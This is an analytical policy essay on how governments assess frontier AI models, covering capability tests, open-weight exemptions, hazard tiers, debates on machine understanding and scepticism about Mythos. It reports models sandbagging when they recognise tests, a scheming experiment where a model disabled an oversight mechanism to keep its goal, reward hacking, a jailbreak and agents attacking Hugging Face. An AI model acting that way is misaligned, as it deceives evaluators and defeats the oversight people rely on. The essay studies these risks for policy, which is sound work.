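### What a capability test can miss

The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities requires a way to compare models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests basing the comparison on existing benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a statistical method called principal component analysis can condense many scores into a few numbers that capture most of the differences between models. The European Commission's research centre, which published the proposal in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, says these numbers can identify the models with high-impact capabilities.

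An overall score suits a law that compares each model with the best available. It is less useful to an official worried about a particular danger, because a model with a middling score could still be very good at hacking if its developer focused on it. The American test measures hacking directly, but it doesn't measure anything else.

Capability tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model may fail because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools, stopped too early or never got past its refusals. A more patient attacker might succeed with the same model, so when a model gets a low score, officials need to know how hard the testers tried. Testers can reduce the risk of missing a capability by switching off safeguards, retraining the model on similar tasks and spending more on each attempt. All of this takes time, and Order 14409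 gives the government no more than 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report* found was becoming more common. Such a model might behave more carefully than usual or deliberately do badly. This is mainly a problem for tests of loss of control, which are meant to show how a model tends to behave when it doesn't recognise a test. Hacking tests are less vulnerable, because a model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can, though a model could still hide this ability by failing on purpose.

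A model can get a misleadingly high score if the test questions were in its training data, since it may have memorized the answers. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful capabilities, keeps its questions private for this reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but publishes each model's results and its testing method. The National Security Agency (NSA) also has secrets about attacks to protect, but it could probably publish more than it does, such as the general kinds of skill it tests and how many models have passed the threshold, without revealing much secret information.

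The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

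An extra assessor would be a sensible check on technical errors but would do less to protect a company from political pressure. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them for other work. The extra assessment would also use up some of the 30 days.

Because the criteria are secret, a company may not know in advance whether its model meets them, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. A developer can calculate for itself whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, but under Order 14409 it has to ask the government whether its model qualifies. Ropes & Gray also notes that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria, and that foreign developers or their governments may not want an American intelligence agency examining their models.

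### The exemption for open-weight models

Order 14409 does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. But after officials presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that open-weight models from American companies would be exempt from review. Only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be expected to submit them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy.

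*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so its exact wording is unknown. Ramkumar's sources also warned that companies and officials could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. They expected that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to take part, but that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not.

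*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. A small company planning to release its weights would benefit from the exemption, but it can't read the framework to check whether it qualifies.

The best argument for the exemption is that open models are less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that these models did not yet match the top American ones, so reviewing them would occupy scarce government experts with models that would probably not reach the threshold. American open models also compete with Chinese ones that anybody can download. If a review delayed only the American models, users might switch to the Chinese ones, which would also remain available to attackers.

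Earlier government research also gives some support for leaving open models alone. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, studied open-weight models for the Biden administration. It found too little evidence about their marginal risks to justify restricting them, but recommended that the government build its ability to monitor them and keep the option of restricting some future models.

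The exemption for open models only makes a difference when an open model is good enough at hacking to meet the threshold, because the test already excludes weaker ones. That is also when a check before release is most valuable, since the developer can't take the weights back afterwards. Even a voluntary review would help, because defenders could use the 30 days to find and fix flaws before everyone had the model.

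NTIA's finding doesn't really support an exemption from testing either. The agency was considering whether to restrict open models and wanted more evidence, and testing the models before release is one of the best ways to get it. CAISI has tested several open-weight models from China, but only after anyone could download them.

The exemption could also lead a developer to publish its model's weights to avoid the review, although giving away a frontier model would be expensive and save only 30 days. A more likely beneficiary is a company such as Nvidia, which sells chips and gains when people run free models on them. It might never have to show the government a model before release, however capable its models became.

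Other laws include open models in their definitions. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and California's definition of a frontier model makes no exception for open weights. Some exemption may be reasonable while open models lag well behind closed ones, but exempting only those that score below a certain level on a test would be safer than exempting all open models.

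### Proposals for hazard levels

Most of these definitions use a single threshold. Some researchers would prefer several tiers, with stricter safeguards at each higher tier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University, explains that tiers could classify AI systems by the harm they might be expected to cause and match each tier to specific precautions. It argues that this would also force people to decide how much risk they will accept. Officials left that question unanswered when they withdrew Fable 5 over a jailbreak.

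Large developers currently choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 requires them to publish those thresholds but does not set them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had become more complete, but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions. Two companies could therefore rate similar models differently while following their own rules.

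The unsigned proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would replace these with a government scale modelled on two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities by whether harm from an accident could spread beyond the site, across the site, or only around the accident. Laboratories that handle microbes have four biosafety levels, from ordinary teaching laboratories to sealed ones where staff wear suits with their own air supply. In both systems the level determines the required precautions, so an inspector can check whether a site has them.

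The nuclear categories assume that safeguards have failed. Biden's order was similar in that a model's refusals did not affect whether it counted as a dual-use foundation model. An AI scale that worked this way would have put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same level, because they share an underlying model. Fable's safeguards would then have had to meet that level's requirements before its public release.

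The hard part would be measuring the hazard. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can weigh or calculate. The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation, which is a poor guide to danger, so the levels would have to rely on capability tests despite their weaknesses. The proposal would at least check the levels against real incidents. Regulators would probably also need a separate rating for each danger, because a model that is good at hacking but bad at biology needs different precautions from one with the opposite skills.

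Under the Future of Life Institute's 2023 tiers, for example, a model would reach the tier for "potential for major harm" if it used 10²⁶ operations or substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks. A national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan in advance, and the developer would have to show that the risk of major harm was below a set limit. Nobody yet knows how to calculate that risk reliably, so the estimate might depend more on the assessor's judgement than on measurement.

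A scale would have more effect if a regulator could enforce it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills or drafts in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. That regulator would have to decide what to do about open weights, which the unsigned proposal doesn't mention. Laboratories can't mail the most dangerous pathogens to anyone who asks. If the same logic applied to the top AI levels, developers could not publish the weights of those models. Under the current American framework, officials reportedly don't even ask to see them first.

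## Does a model have to be intelligent to be dangerous?

Officials can classify models by what they do without asking whether the models understand anything, but perhaps they should ask. If today's models only imitate understanding, their test scores might exaggerate what they could do outside a test, and it might make no sense to worry that they will pursue their own aims. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about machine understanding for decades, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided". Governments therefore need to know whether they can reasonably act before anyone settles the question.

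### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote software that answered questions about simple stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers will infer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's software could draw similar conclusions, and some researchers claimed that it literally understood the stories.

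The philosopher John Searle replied with a thought experiment in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room. People outside pass him Chinese symbols, and he follows rules in English for choosing which symbols to hand back, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and the ones he hands back are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers will be as good as a native speaker's, but he still won't understand any Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too only follows rules about the shapes of symbols.

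In his view, the computer lacks intentionality, the property that makes a mental state about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, but the symbols in the room aren't about anything as far as the person handling them can tell.

Some critics reply that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, including the man, the rule book and his notes. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. A critic can insist that the man's head now holds two systems, one of which understands Chinese without his knowing it. Searle finds this absurd, but people who don't share his intuition have no strong reason to agree. Others suggest putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replies that the camera would only supply more symbols.

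Searle's Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the room performs perfectly. Searle accepts that a system can have "human capacities in some realm without having any intentionality at all", and gives his desk adding machine as an example. So if someone passed in a question about how to break into a bank's network, the answer would be as useful to a thief as one from a Chinese-speaking expert.

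Searle also remarks that a computer simulation of a fire won't burn down the neighbourhood, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. Whatever this shows about minds, a model can still harm a bank. Unlike the simulated fire, the attack code a model writes is real, and it runs on the bank's computers just as a person's would.

### The octopus and the parrot

A newer version of the argument concerns language models. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. For them, understanding an expression means working out that intention. They argue that a system trained only to predict text has access only to form, so it cannot learn meaning however much text it gets.

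They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying to A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it sends back "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't give her a useful answer. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

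Bender and Koller predict that any system trained only on form will, like their octopus, eventually fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it can't connect its words to the world. Searle's room passes every test, so if he is right, a model without understanding could behave exactly like one with it. Bender and Koller's argument matters more to policy because, if they are right, there are some things that a model trained only on form cannot do.

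A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability and without reference to meaning. The paper was a warning, though people now often use the term it introduced, "stochastic parrot", to dismiss worries about AI. It describes how extremists could use GPT-3, a 2020 model, to fill a recruitment forum with messages from invented supporters. It also mentions a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a faulty machine translation.

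In both examples, people are harmed partly because readers assume somebody meant what the text says. A model's lack of understanding doesn't prevent this harm, and in the translation case it probably contributed to it.

### Understanding as something a system does

Other researchers explain understanding by what happens inside a system and what that enables it to do. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe understanding something as grasping how its parts connect, which helps in unfamiliar situations. They look for mechanisms that could give a model this ability.

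In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model processed references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. To check that the pattern affected the model's answers, they raised it to ten times its normal maximum. When they then asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

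*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that current models have no such set of abstract concepts, which is hard to reconcile with the bridge experiment. A follower of Searle could still accept the experiment and deny that the pattern is *about* the bridge, since the model has only ever connected the pattern with words and images. Experiments that show what a pattern does may never satisfy someone who thinks understanding requires more.

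In a 1984 talk, *The threats to computing science*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". A submarine moves through water under its own power, and whether we call that swimming depends on how we use the word. A ship's captain who fears an attack needs to know the submarine's speed, range and weapons.

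Dijkstra compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim. He was complaining about confusion among computing's founders and gave no argument for the comparison. It fits best if the dispute about understanding is only about words. Searle would deny that, because he thinks there is a fact about whether anyone in his Chinese room understands Chinese. But even if there is a true answer about whether submarines swim, a captain can ignore the question, provided the answer wouldn't change what the submarine does.

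### The argument for separating policy from the dispute

The case for acting without settling the dispute has three premises:

1. The harm a system does depends on what its outputs and actions bring about.
2. People can observe those effects without settling whether the system understands.
3. Protective policy should respond to expected harm.

If all three are true, policy need not wait for the dispute to end.

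Under the first premise, intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a fairly limited system can have serious effects if many people use it or if it has a critical job, while a system that only produces text has fewer direct ways to act. A model can also harm people without anyone intending it, as when a user follows bad advice or other software acts on an answer nobody checked.

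This premise doesn't cover harm to the model itself. If a model were conscious, people might harm it, and an assessment of its effects on others would miss that harm. The argument is about protecting people from models, so it leaves open what we might owe to a model.

The second premise is plausible because testers observe such effects all the time. When AISI ran Mythos on a simulated company network, the model either took over the network or didn't, and the testers could tell which without a theory of meaning. The argument's weakest point is that they observed a past event in a test, whereas officials want to know about future events elsewhere.

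The third premise is about protection rather than blame. Criminal courts consider whether a defendant meant to kill because intent affects what punishment is deserved, but a health officer can quarantine a traveller without finding the traveller guilty of anything. Similarly, a model's state of mind might matter a great deal in deciding whether to hold it responsible for a crime, but it matters much less to an official deciding whether to require a safeguard.

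A little arithmetic shows when the dispute would matter. Let *u* be the probability that a model understands, in whichever sense people are arguing about. Let *H*₁ be the harm officials should expect if it does, and *H*₀ the harm they should expect if it doesn't. The expected harm overall is:

E = uH₁ + (1 − u)H₀

If *H*₁ and *H*₀ are equal, *u* does not affect the expected harm. For example, if both are $10 million, a new argument could raise *u* from 0.1 to 0.9 and the expected harm would still be $10 million.

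Now suppose that *H*₁ is $10 million but *H*₀ is only $2 million, perhaps because a model without understanding would fail against unfamiliar defences. With *u* at 0.5, the expected harm is $6 million. A $1 million safeguard that prevents all of it is worth buying whether or not the model understands. If the same safeguard costs $5 million, it is worth buying only if the model understands, so the dispute affects the decision. Officials could still use the $6 million estimate to decide without waiting for an answer, but they would have a reason to pay for research.

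The philosophical dispute therefore affects policy only if the two sides' estimates of harm differ enough to change what officials should do.

### Pathogens, malware and encryption

Governments already control many things that nobody considers intelligent. A virus, for example, can cause an epidemic without having goals in the ordinary sense. The United States keeps a list of dangerous biological agents, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Laboratories must register to hold these agents, and staff must pass security checks. Regulators consider how easily an agent spreads and how many people it kills.

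The comparison between AI models and viruses fails in two ways. Strict controls on frontier models would affect millions of people who use them for ordinary work, while few people outside laboratories need a vial of Ebola. Doctors also have records of past outbreaks, but there is no similar record of catastrophes caused by AI. Besides using those records, virologists study how a virus enters cells to predict which mutations would make it worse. Regulators likewise need to know how a model works, even if they ignore whether it has a mind.

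Self-spreading malware is a better comparison for loss of control, because it can do harm its author didn't intend without being intelligent. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It kept infecting machines that already had it, and thousands slowed down or became unusable. Morris apparently hadn't meant to cripple them. An appeals court still upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage.

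But the Morris worm followed fixed instructions. Within days, experts had analysed its code and could predict what it would do on any machine. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and an AI agent can take steps that its developer never wrote or foresaw. An agent's past behaviour is therefore a poorer guide to what it will do next than the worm's was.

Encryption software, which scrambles messages so only someone with the right key can read them, is the closest dual-use parallel to AI models. For decades US law listed it as a munition, alongside guns and missiles, and companies needed a licence to export strong versions. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their communications. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, and his administration relaxed the rules much further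 in 2000.

The comparison between AI models and encryption fails here because encryption does one well-defined thing, and a general-purpose model does not. Mathematicians can estimate how long a given code would take to break, and rewording a request won't make the software do something else. Encryption also harms states mostly by keeping information from them, whereas a model can help someone attack them directly.

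Strong encryption spread abroad despite the US government's controls, and American companies sold deliberately weakened versions to foreign customers. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys, which attackers could exploit. The government was right that software with no mind could affect national security, but its controls left some ordinary users less safe. The three comparisons show that a state doesn't need to find a mind in something before controlling it, but they can't show that controlling AI models would work.

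### Will a model cope with something new?

Tests cover only some situations, so officials must guess how a model would behave in the rest, and their guesses may depend on how they think models work. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A similar machine with a table of every known way to break into a computer would be as dangerous as a brilliant hacker against systems covered by the table, but harmless against any others. Officials who tested it only on systems covered by the table couldn't distinguish it from the hacker.

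Bender and Koller describe a small-scale example of this with BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Researchers added examples that negated part of the originals, so that particular words no longer hinted at the right answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. Someone who had relied on the first score would have expected far too much of the model.

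But tests can also lead people to expect too little of a model. Beckmann and Queloz discuss "grokking", in which a model apparently just memorises its training examples for a long time, then abruptly becomes good at new ones. The model usually also becomes simpler by some measures as this happens, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a rule. A developer who tested the model shortly before the change would have underestimated it.

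Testers can partly answer this objection by making new tests, as AISI did with Zero Energy. Memorised attacks alone poorly explain the Astra models' success on a network with no planned route to find, though memorised knowledge surely helped, as it helps human experts.

Bender and Koller's prediction may also apply less to today's models, because they were discussing systems that learn only from predicting text. Many current models also learn from pictures, from people's ratings of their answers, and from trying tasks and seeing whether they succeeded. This matters especially for hacking, which depends more on understanding computers than on understanding physical objects. Bender and Koller treat the meaning of a Java program as the relation between its inputs and outputs, and a model that runs its own code during training gets direct evidence about that relation.

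Proof that models do or don't understand would probably not help officials much in predicting what models will do. Beckmann and Queloz argue that sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts exist side by side in the same model. An official who learned that a model understands some things would still have to find out whether it uses a shortcut on the task at hand. Research into the mechanisms could help with that.

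The objection is stronger where testers can't safely complete a test. A simulated company network uses much the same software as a real one, so success in the simulation is fairly direct evidence. But nobody can responsibly test whether a novice with a model's help could make and release a deadly virus. Testers have to use substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and then judge how far the skill would carry over. People with different views of how models work could reasonably disagree about that, even after seeing the same scores.

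### Can something without desires escape control?

Searle objected to fears of runaway AI in a 2014 review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He accepted that behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly a plane, he asked, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" But he thought that a computer could set out to destroy us only if it had real motives, which require consciousness. He added that it is easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill, so his objection did not extend to worries about misuse.

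The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He said that human ambition comes from our evolution and that an intelligent machine need not share it.

The usual reply defines a goal by its function, so that a system has a goal if it tends to bring about a particular result from many starting points and changes its methods when something gets in the way. By this definition, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had the goal of winning. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, a research institute that worries about advanced AI, describes a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls the pieces that could crush them. While trapped, that person would care which outcomes the computer tends to produce and how good it is at producing them, not whether it truly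 plays chess or wants to win.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, said the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He explained that a system could do great damage without any ill will. If its score depends on only some of the things its choices affect, it will often push the others to extremes to improve that score. Suppose a company scores its delivery software only on speed. The software's decisions also affect noise, fuel use and road safety, but these don't change its score, so it will give up a lot of safety to save a few seconds unless someone has limited what it may do.

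A thermostat also has a goal in the functional sense, since it keeps bringing a room back to the same temperature. Searle thought it ridiculous to credit thermostats with beliefs, and the functional definition does seem too broad as a test for having a mind. It is more useful for explaining danger. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, but an agent with internet access and the ability to write code has many more ways to reach a result, including some its operators would have forbidden if they had thought of them. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, argues on similar grounds that Searle has it backwards, because the danger of AI is in its behaviour.

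A language model works by predicting the next piece of text, but it can still be part of a system that pursues goals. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against confusing how developers train a model with what the finished product does. Software around the model can treat its text as a command, carry it out and feed the result back to the model, which then produces another command. Lin notes that this loop can work as a decision-maker, although each step is still a prediction. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face through such a loop.

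The definition of loss of control mentions only the operators' intentions, not the model's. A system can sometimes be dangerous without even functional goals. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that systems that do exactly what people tell them may be more dangerous than ones that rebel.

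### Lessons from a chimpanzee

The functional reply shows that a model could have dangerous goals without having a mind. Whether a particular model has them is an empirical question, and the evidence is easy to misread. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. These researchers work at Britain's AISI, so they are unlikely to dismiss AI's risks.

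Early researchers of ape language relied on striking anecdotes and didn't rule out the duller explanation that the animals made signs until they got what they wanted. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she saw a swan she signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's sixteen-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange.

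Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in some AI experiments. In one, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then came across information suggesting its developers wanted something different. In some runs, it protected its original goal by improper means, such as disabling an oversight mechanism. The model might have a dangerous tendency, or it might have taken an emphatic instruction literally.

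It matters to an official which of those explanations is right, even though the behaviour was the same, because they predict different behaviour later. If the instruction caused the behaviour, developers can largely fix the problem by writing better instructions, but if training has given the model a lasting tendency to resist oversight, better instructions may only hide it. Experiments can help distinguish the two, for instance by removing the emphatic instruction and seeing whether the behaviour continues.

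Summerfield and colleagues also think there are good theoretical reasons to expect trouble. Models trained to earn a reward often earn it in ways their developers didn't want, and they already set themselves intermediate tasks without being told to, such as downloading software they need. The researchers ask for better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

### What the word "capability" assumes

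A critic may suspect that officials who ask about a model's capabilities instead of its intelligence have only changed the word. When we say that a person can speak French, we expect her to manage in a restaurant or on the telephone, not just to have once answered ten questions correctly. Saying that a model "can hack" or "can reason scientifically" seems to credit it with the same kind of general competence, which is part of what the sceptics deny.

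*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that multiple-choice exams written for humans may be a poor guide to what models can do in real use. A person who passes a medical exam probably has many other skills that the exam doesn't measure, because people who lack them seldom pass, but a model might pass without them. The report adds that experts often disagree about risk because they interpret capabilities, such as scientific reasoning, differently.

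Lin recommends describing a system by the tasks it reliably performs, and specifying the tools and settings it had. For example, we can say "Mythos took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, with no defenders and a limit of 100 million tokens" without assuming anything about the model's mind. "Mythos can hack companies" is easier to remember, but it includes a prediction about networks on which nobody tested the model. Officials who write rules should start with the first kind of statement and justify any move to the second.

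A rule based on capability is worthless unless test results reveal something about behaviour outside the test, so governments can't entirely avoid inferring one from the other. The remaining objection is that a skill may not carry over to new situations. Using the word "capability" doesn't require a theory of the mind, but it can involve an unstated prediction that the skill will carry over.

### How far the separation holds

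When a person misuses a model, policy hardly depends on whether the model is intelligent, because the person supplies whatever it lacks. In the octopus story, A alone makes sense of the replies, and a criminal who uses a model does the same with its answers. He knows what a bank is and which answers look promising, he can try again when one fails, and he has his own motives. Even a model that was only a stochastic parrot could help him if enough of its suggestions worked. Testers can measure that help by comparing how people do with the model and with only a search engine. The main exception is when nobody can safely finish the test, as with biological weapons, and officials have to rely partly on a view of how models work.

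When the concern is loss of control, the question of danger is only partly separate from the question of intelligence. Officials can set aside consciousness, real desire and Searle's intentionality, because an agent needs none of these to do something its operators would have forbidden. But they still have to consider what causes the agent's behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability from propensity, which is how inclined a system is to do something it is able to do. In misuse the inclination comes from the user, but in loss of control it has to come from the system, and tests of what a model can do when instructed reveal little about what it will do without instructions. Propensity is also harder to measure because models can recognise tests.

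Officials need less evidence to require precautions than to waive them. They can require a company to isolate its test systems or keep a working off switch without a theory of how a model works, because those precautions make sense on any plausible explanation of why agents misbehave. To declare a model safe to run without them, officials would need good evidence about why it behaves as it does, and a long record of good behaviour in tests might not be enough.

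## Are the warnings about dangerous models exaggerated?

Officials usually don't need to decide whether a model understands anything, but they do need to consider whether it is much less capable than its maker says. If Mythos Preview was only slightly better at hacking than models anyone could download, governments spent much of 2026 reacting to an exaggeration. Several researchers raised this possibility within days of Anthropic's announcement in April.

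### Doubts about Mythos

In the essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie compared Anthropic's announcement of Mythos to a "highlight reel". Anthropic had described spectacular successes, such as Mythos turning flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, when the company's previous best model had managed two. But it hadn't disclosed how often Mythos reported flaws that weren't there. Schneier and Lie note that other models that catch nearly every real bug also report convincing but imaginary ones in correct code.

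False alarms affect how dangerous a model is, because somebody has to sort them from the real flaws. If most of its findings are false, the model mainly helps experts, who can do this sorting, while an accurate model could also help novices.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the same complaint. She added that Anthropic hadn't compared Mythos with the automated security tools people already used.

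The Firefox result has another weakness. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that Anthropic tested its models on an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's critical defences. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, also complained that the test was much easier than a real attack, because Anthropic had turned off "sandboxing", which stops code on a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The jump from two attacks to 181 is still good evidence that Mythos was better than its predecessor, since both models faced the same easier target, but it is a poor guide to how often Mythos could break into a browser in actual use.

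Other critics tried to show that cheaper models could do the same work. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find bugs in open-source software, gave eight models the code samples Anthropic had published. All eight found Anthropic's showcase example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* explains that AISLE told the models which code to examine and hinted at the kind of bug to look for. Even with this help, only one of the eight fully identified a second flaw, in OpenBSD.

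Finding a flaw in a short passage of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. AISLE answers that software around a cheap model can feed it the code piece by piece. An attacker could do that too, so the experiment suggests that Mythos is less special, but not that hospitals or banks are any safer.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport considered it ordinary progress that Mythos scored 83.1% on a hacking benchmark, against 66.6% for an earlier model. The same figures mean that Mythos failed about half as often. An official can't tell from either description whether Mythos can complete attacks that the earlier model could not.

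Most of these critics wanted more outside scrutiny of AI companies. Schneier and Lie called for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funding for academic researchers to test the models. Marcus suspected the claims were overblown, but argued in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that an AI system can do harm without matching human intelligence. He endorsed a friend's argument that governments need to oversee releases because the public can't tell justified alarm from advertising. He also wanted an international agency and a treaty.

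The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, criticised the government more directly after the June order against Anthropic. It wrote that regulators "should be cutting through the hype, not feeding it". It argued that the ability to find and exploit software flaws was hardly new for a language model, and that rivals were already closing whatever gap existed. EFF opposes export controls on models, as it opposed them on encryption software in the 1990s, because it regards code as speech that the US Constitution protects. But it accepts that the real risks may justify limited rules, as long as they are rational and treat companies evenly.

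### Two broader criticisms

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will behave like a new species with its own ambitions. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. According to a summary in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, they describe technology as spreading in three stages. Invention produces a new model, innovation turns it into a useful tool, and diffusion is the tool's widespread adoption. They think most recent progress in generative AI has been invention, and that diffusion is still a long way off.

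Narayanan adds in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology* that tests of a model don't show whether the products built on it are useful. By the same reasoning, a high score on a hacking test doesn't show that criminals will soon use the model well.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put less effort into making models harmless and more into protecting the systems that people might attack. They compare making models harmless to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things" (quoted in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). A short review before release can still fit this approach, because it can give defenders time to repair their software.

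The argument about slow adoption applies better to benefits than to attacks. A law firm has to train its staff and rewrite its contracts before a new tool changes much, but a criminal group can start using a model the day it gets access. The Hugging Face attack didn't depend on adoption at all, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

Emily Bender, the linguist who devised the octopus story with Alexander Koller, makes a different complaint. In *The AI Con*, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that those who promise AI will save the world and those who fear it will end the world both overrate the same products. They would rather governments required openness about how companies build these systems, held the companies accountable for present harms and protected workers. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender telling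 the BBC that the alarm about Mythos fitted a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She thinks the alarm distracts from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

This is a reasonable warning about how governments use their limited attention. But a company that treats its workers badly can also have built a model that is good at breaking into networks, so the mistreatment is not evidence that the model is harmless.

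### Danger as advertising

Khlaaf called the Mythos announcement "a marketing post" in a comment to the Guardian listed by the AI Now Institute. In June, Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* described the tactic as "Scare, hype, release". He noted that Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the public, the company's valuation had then risen sharply, and two months later it had added some safeguards and put a new version on sale. He traced the pattern to 2019, when OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. The people behind that announcement included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic.

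GPT-2 is a good example for the sceptics. It couldn't suggest a way to fend off a bear, and OpenAI published the full model within the year without any obvious disaster. But a cautious company that didn't know what its model could do would also sometimes raise a false alarm.

Companies can also make a true story more alarming by leaving things out. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses a story from GPT-4's system card, the document OpenAI published about the model's training and failures. The card omits the human prompts and interventions that helped produce the model's behaviour. The article suggests companies may volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy."

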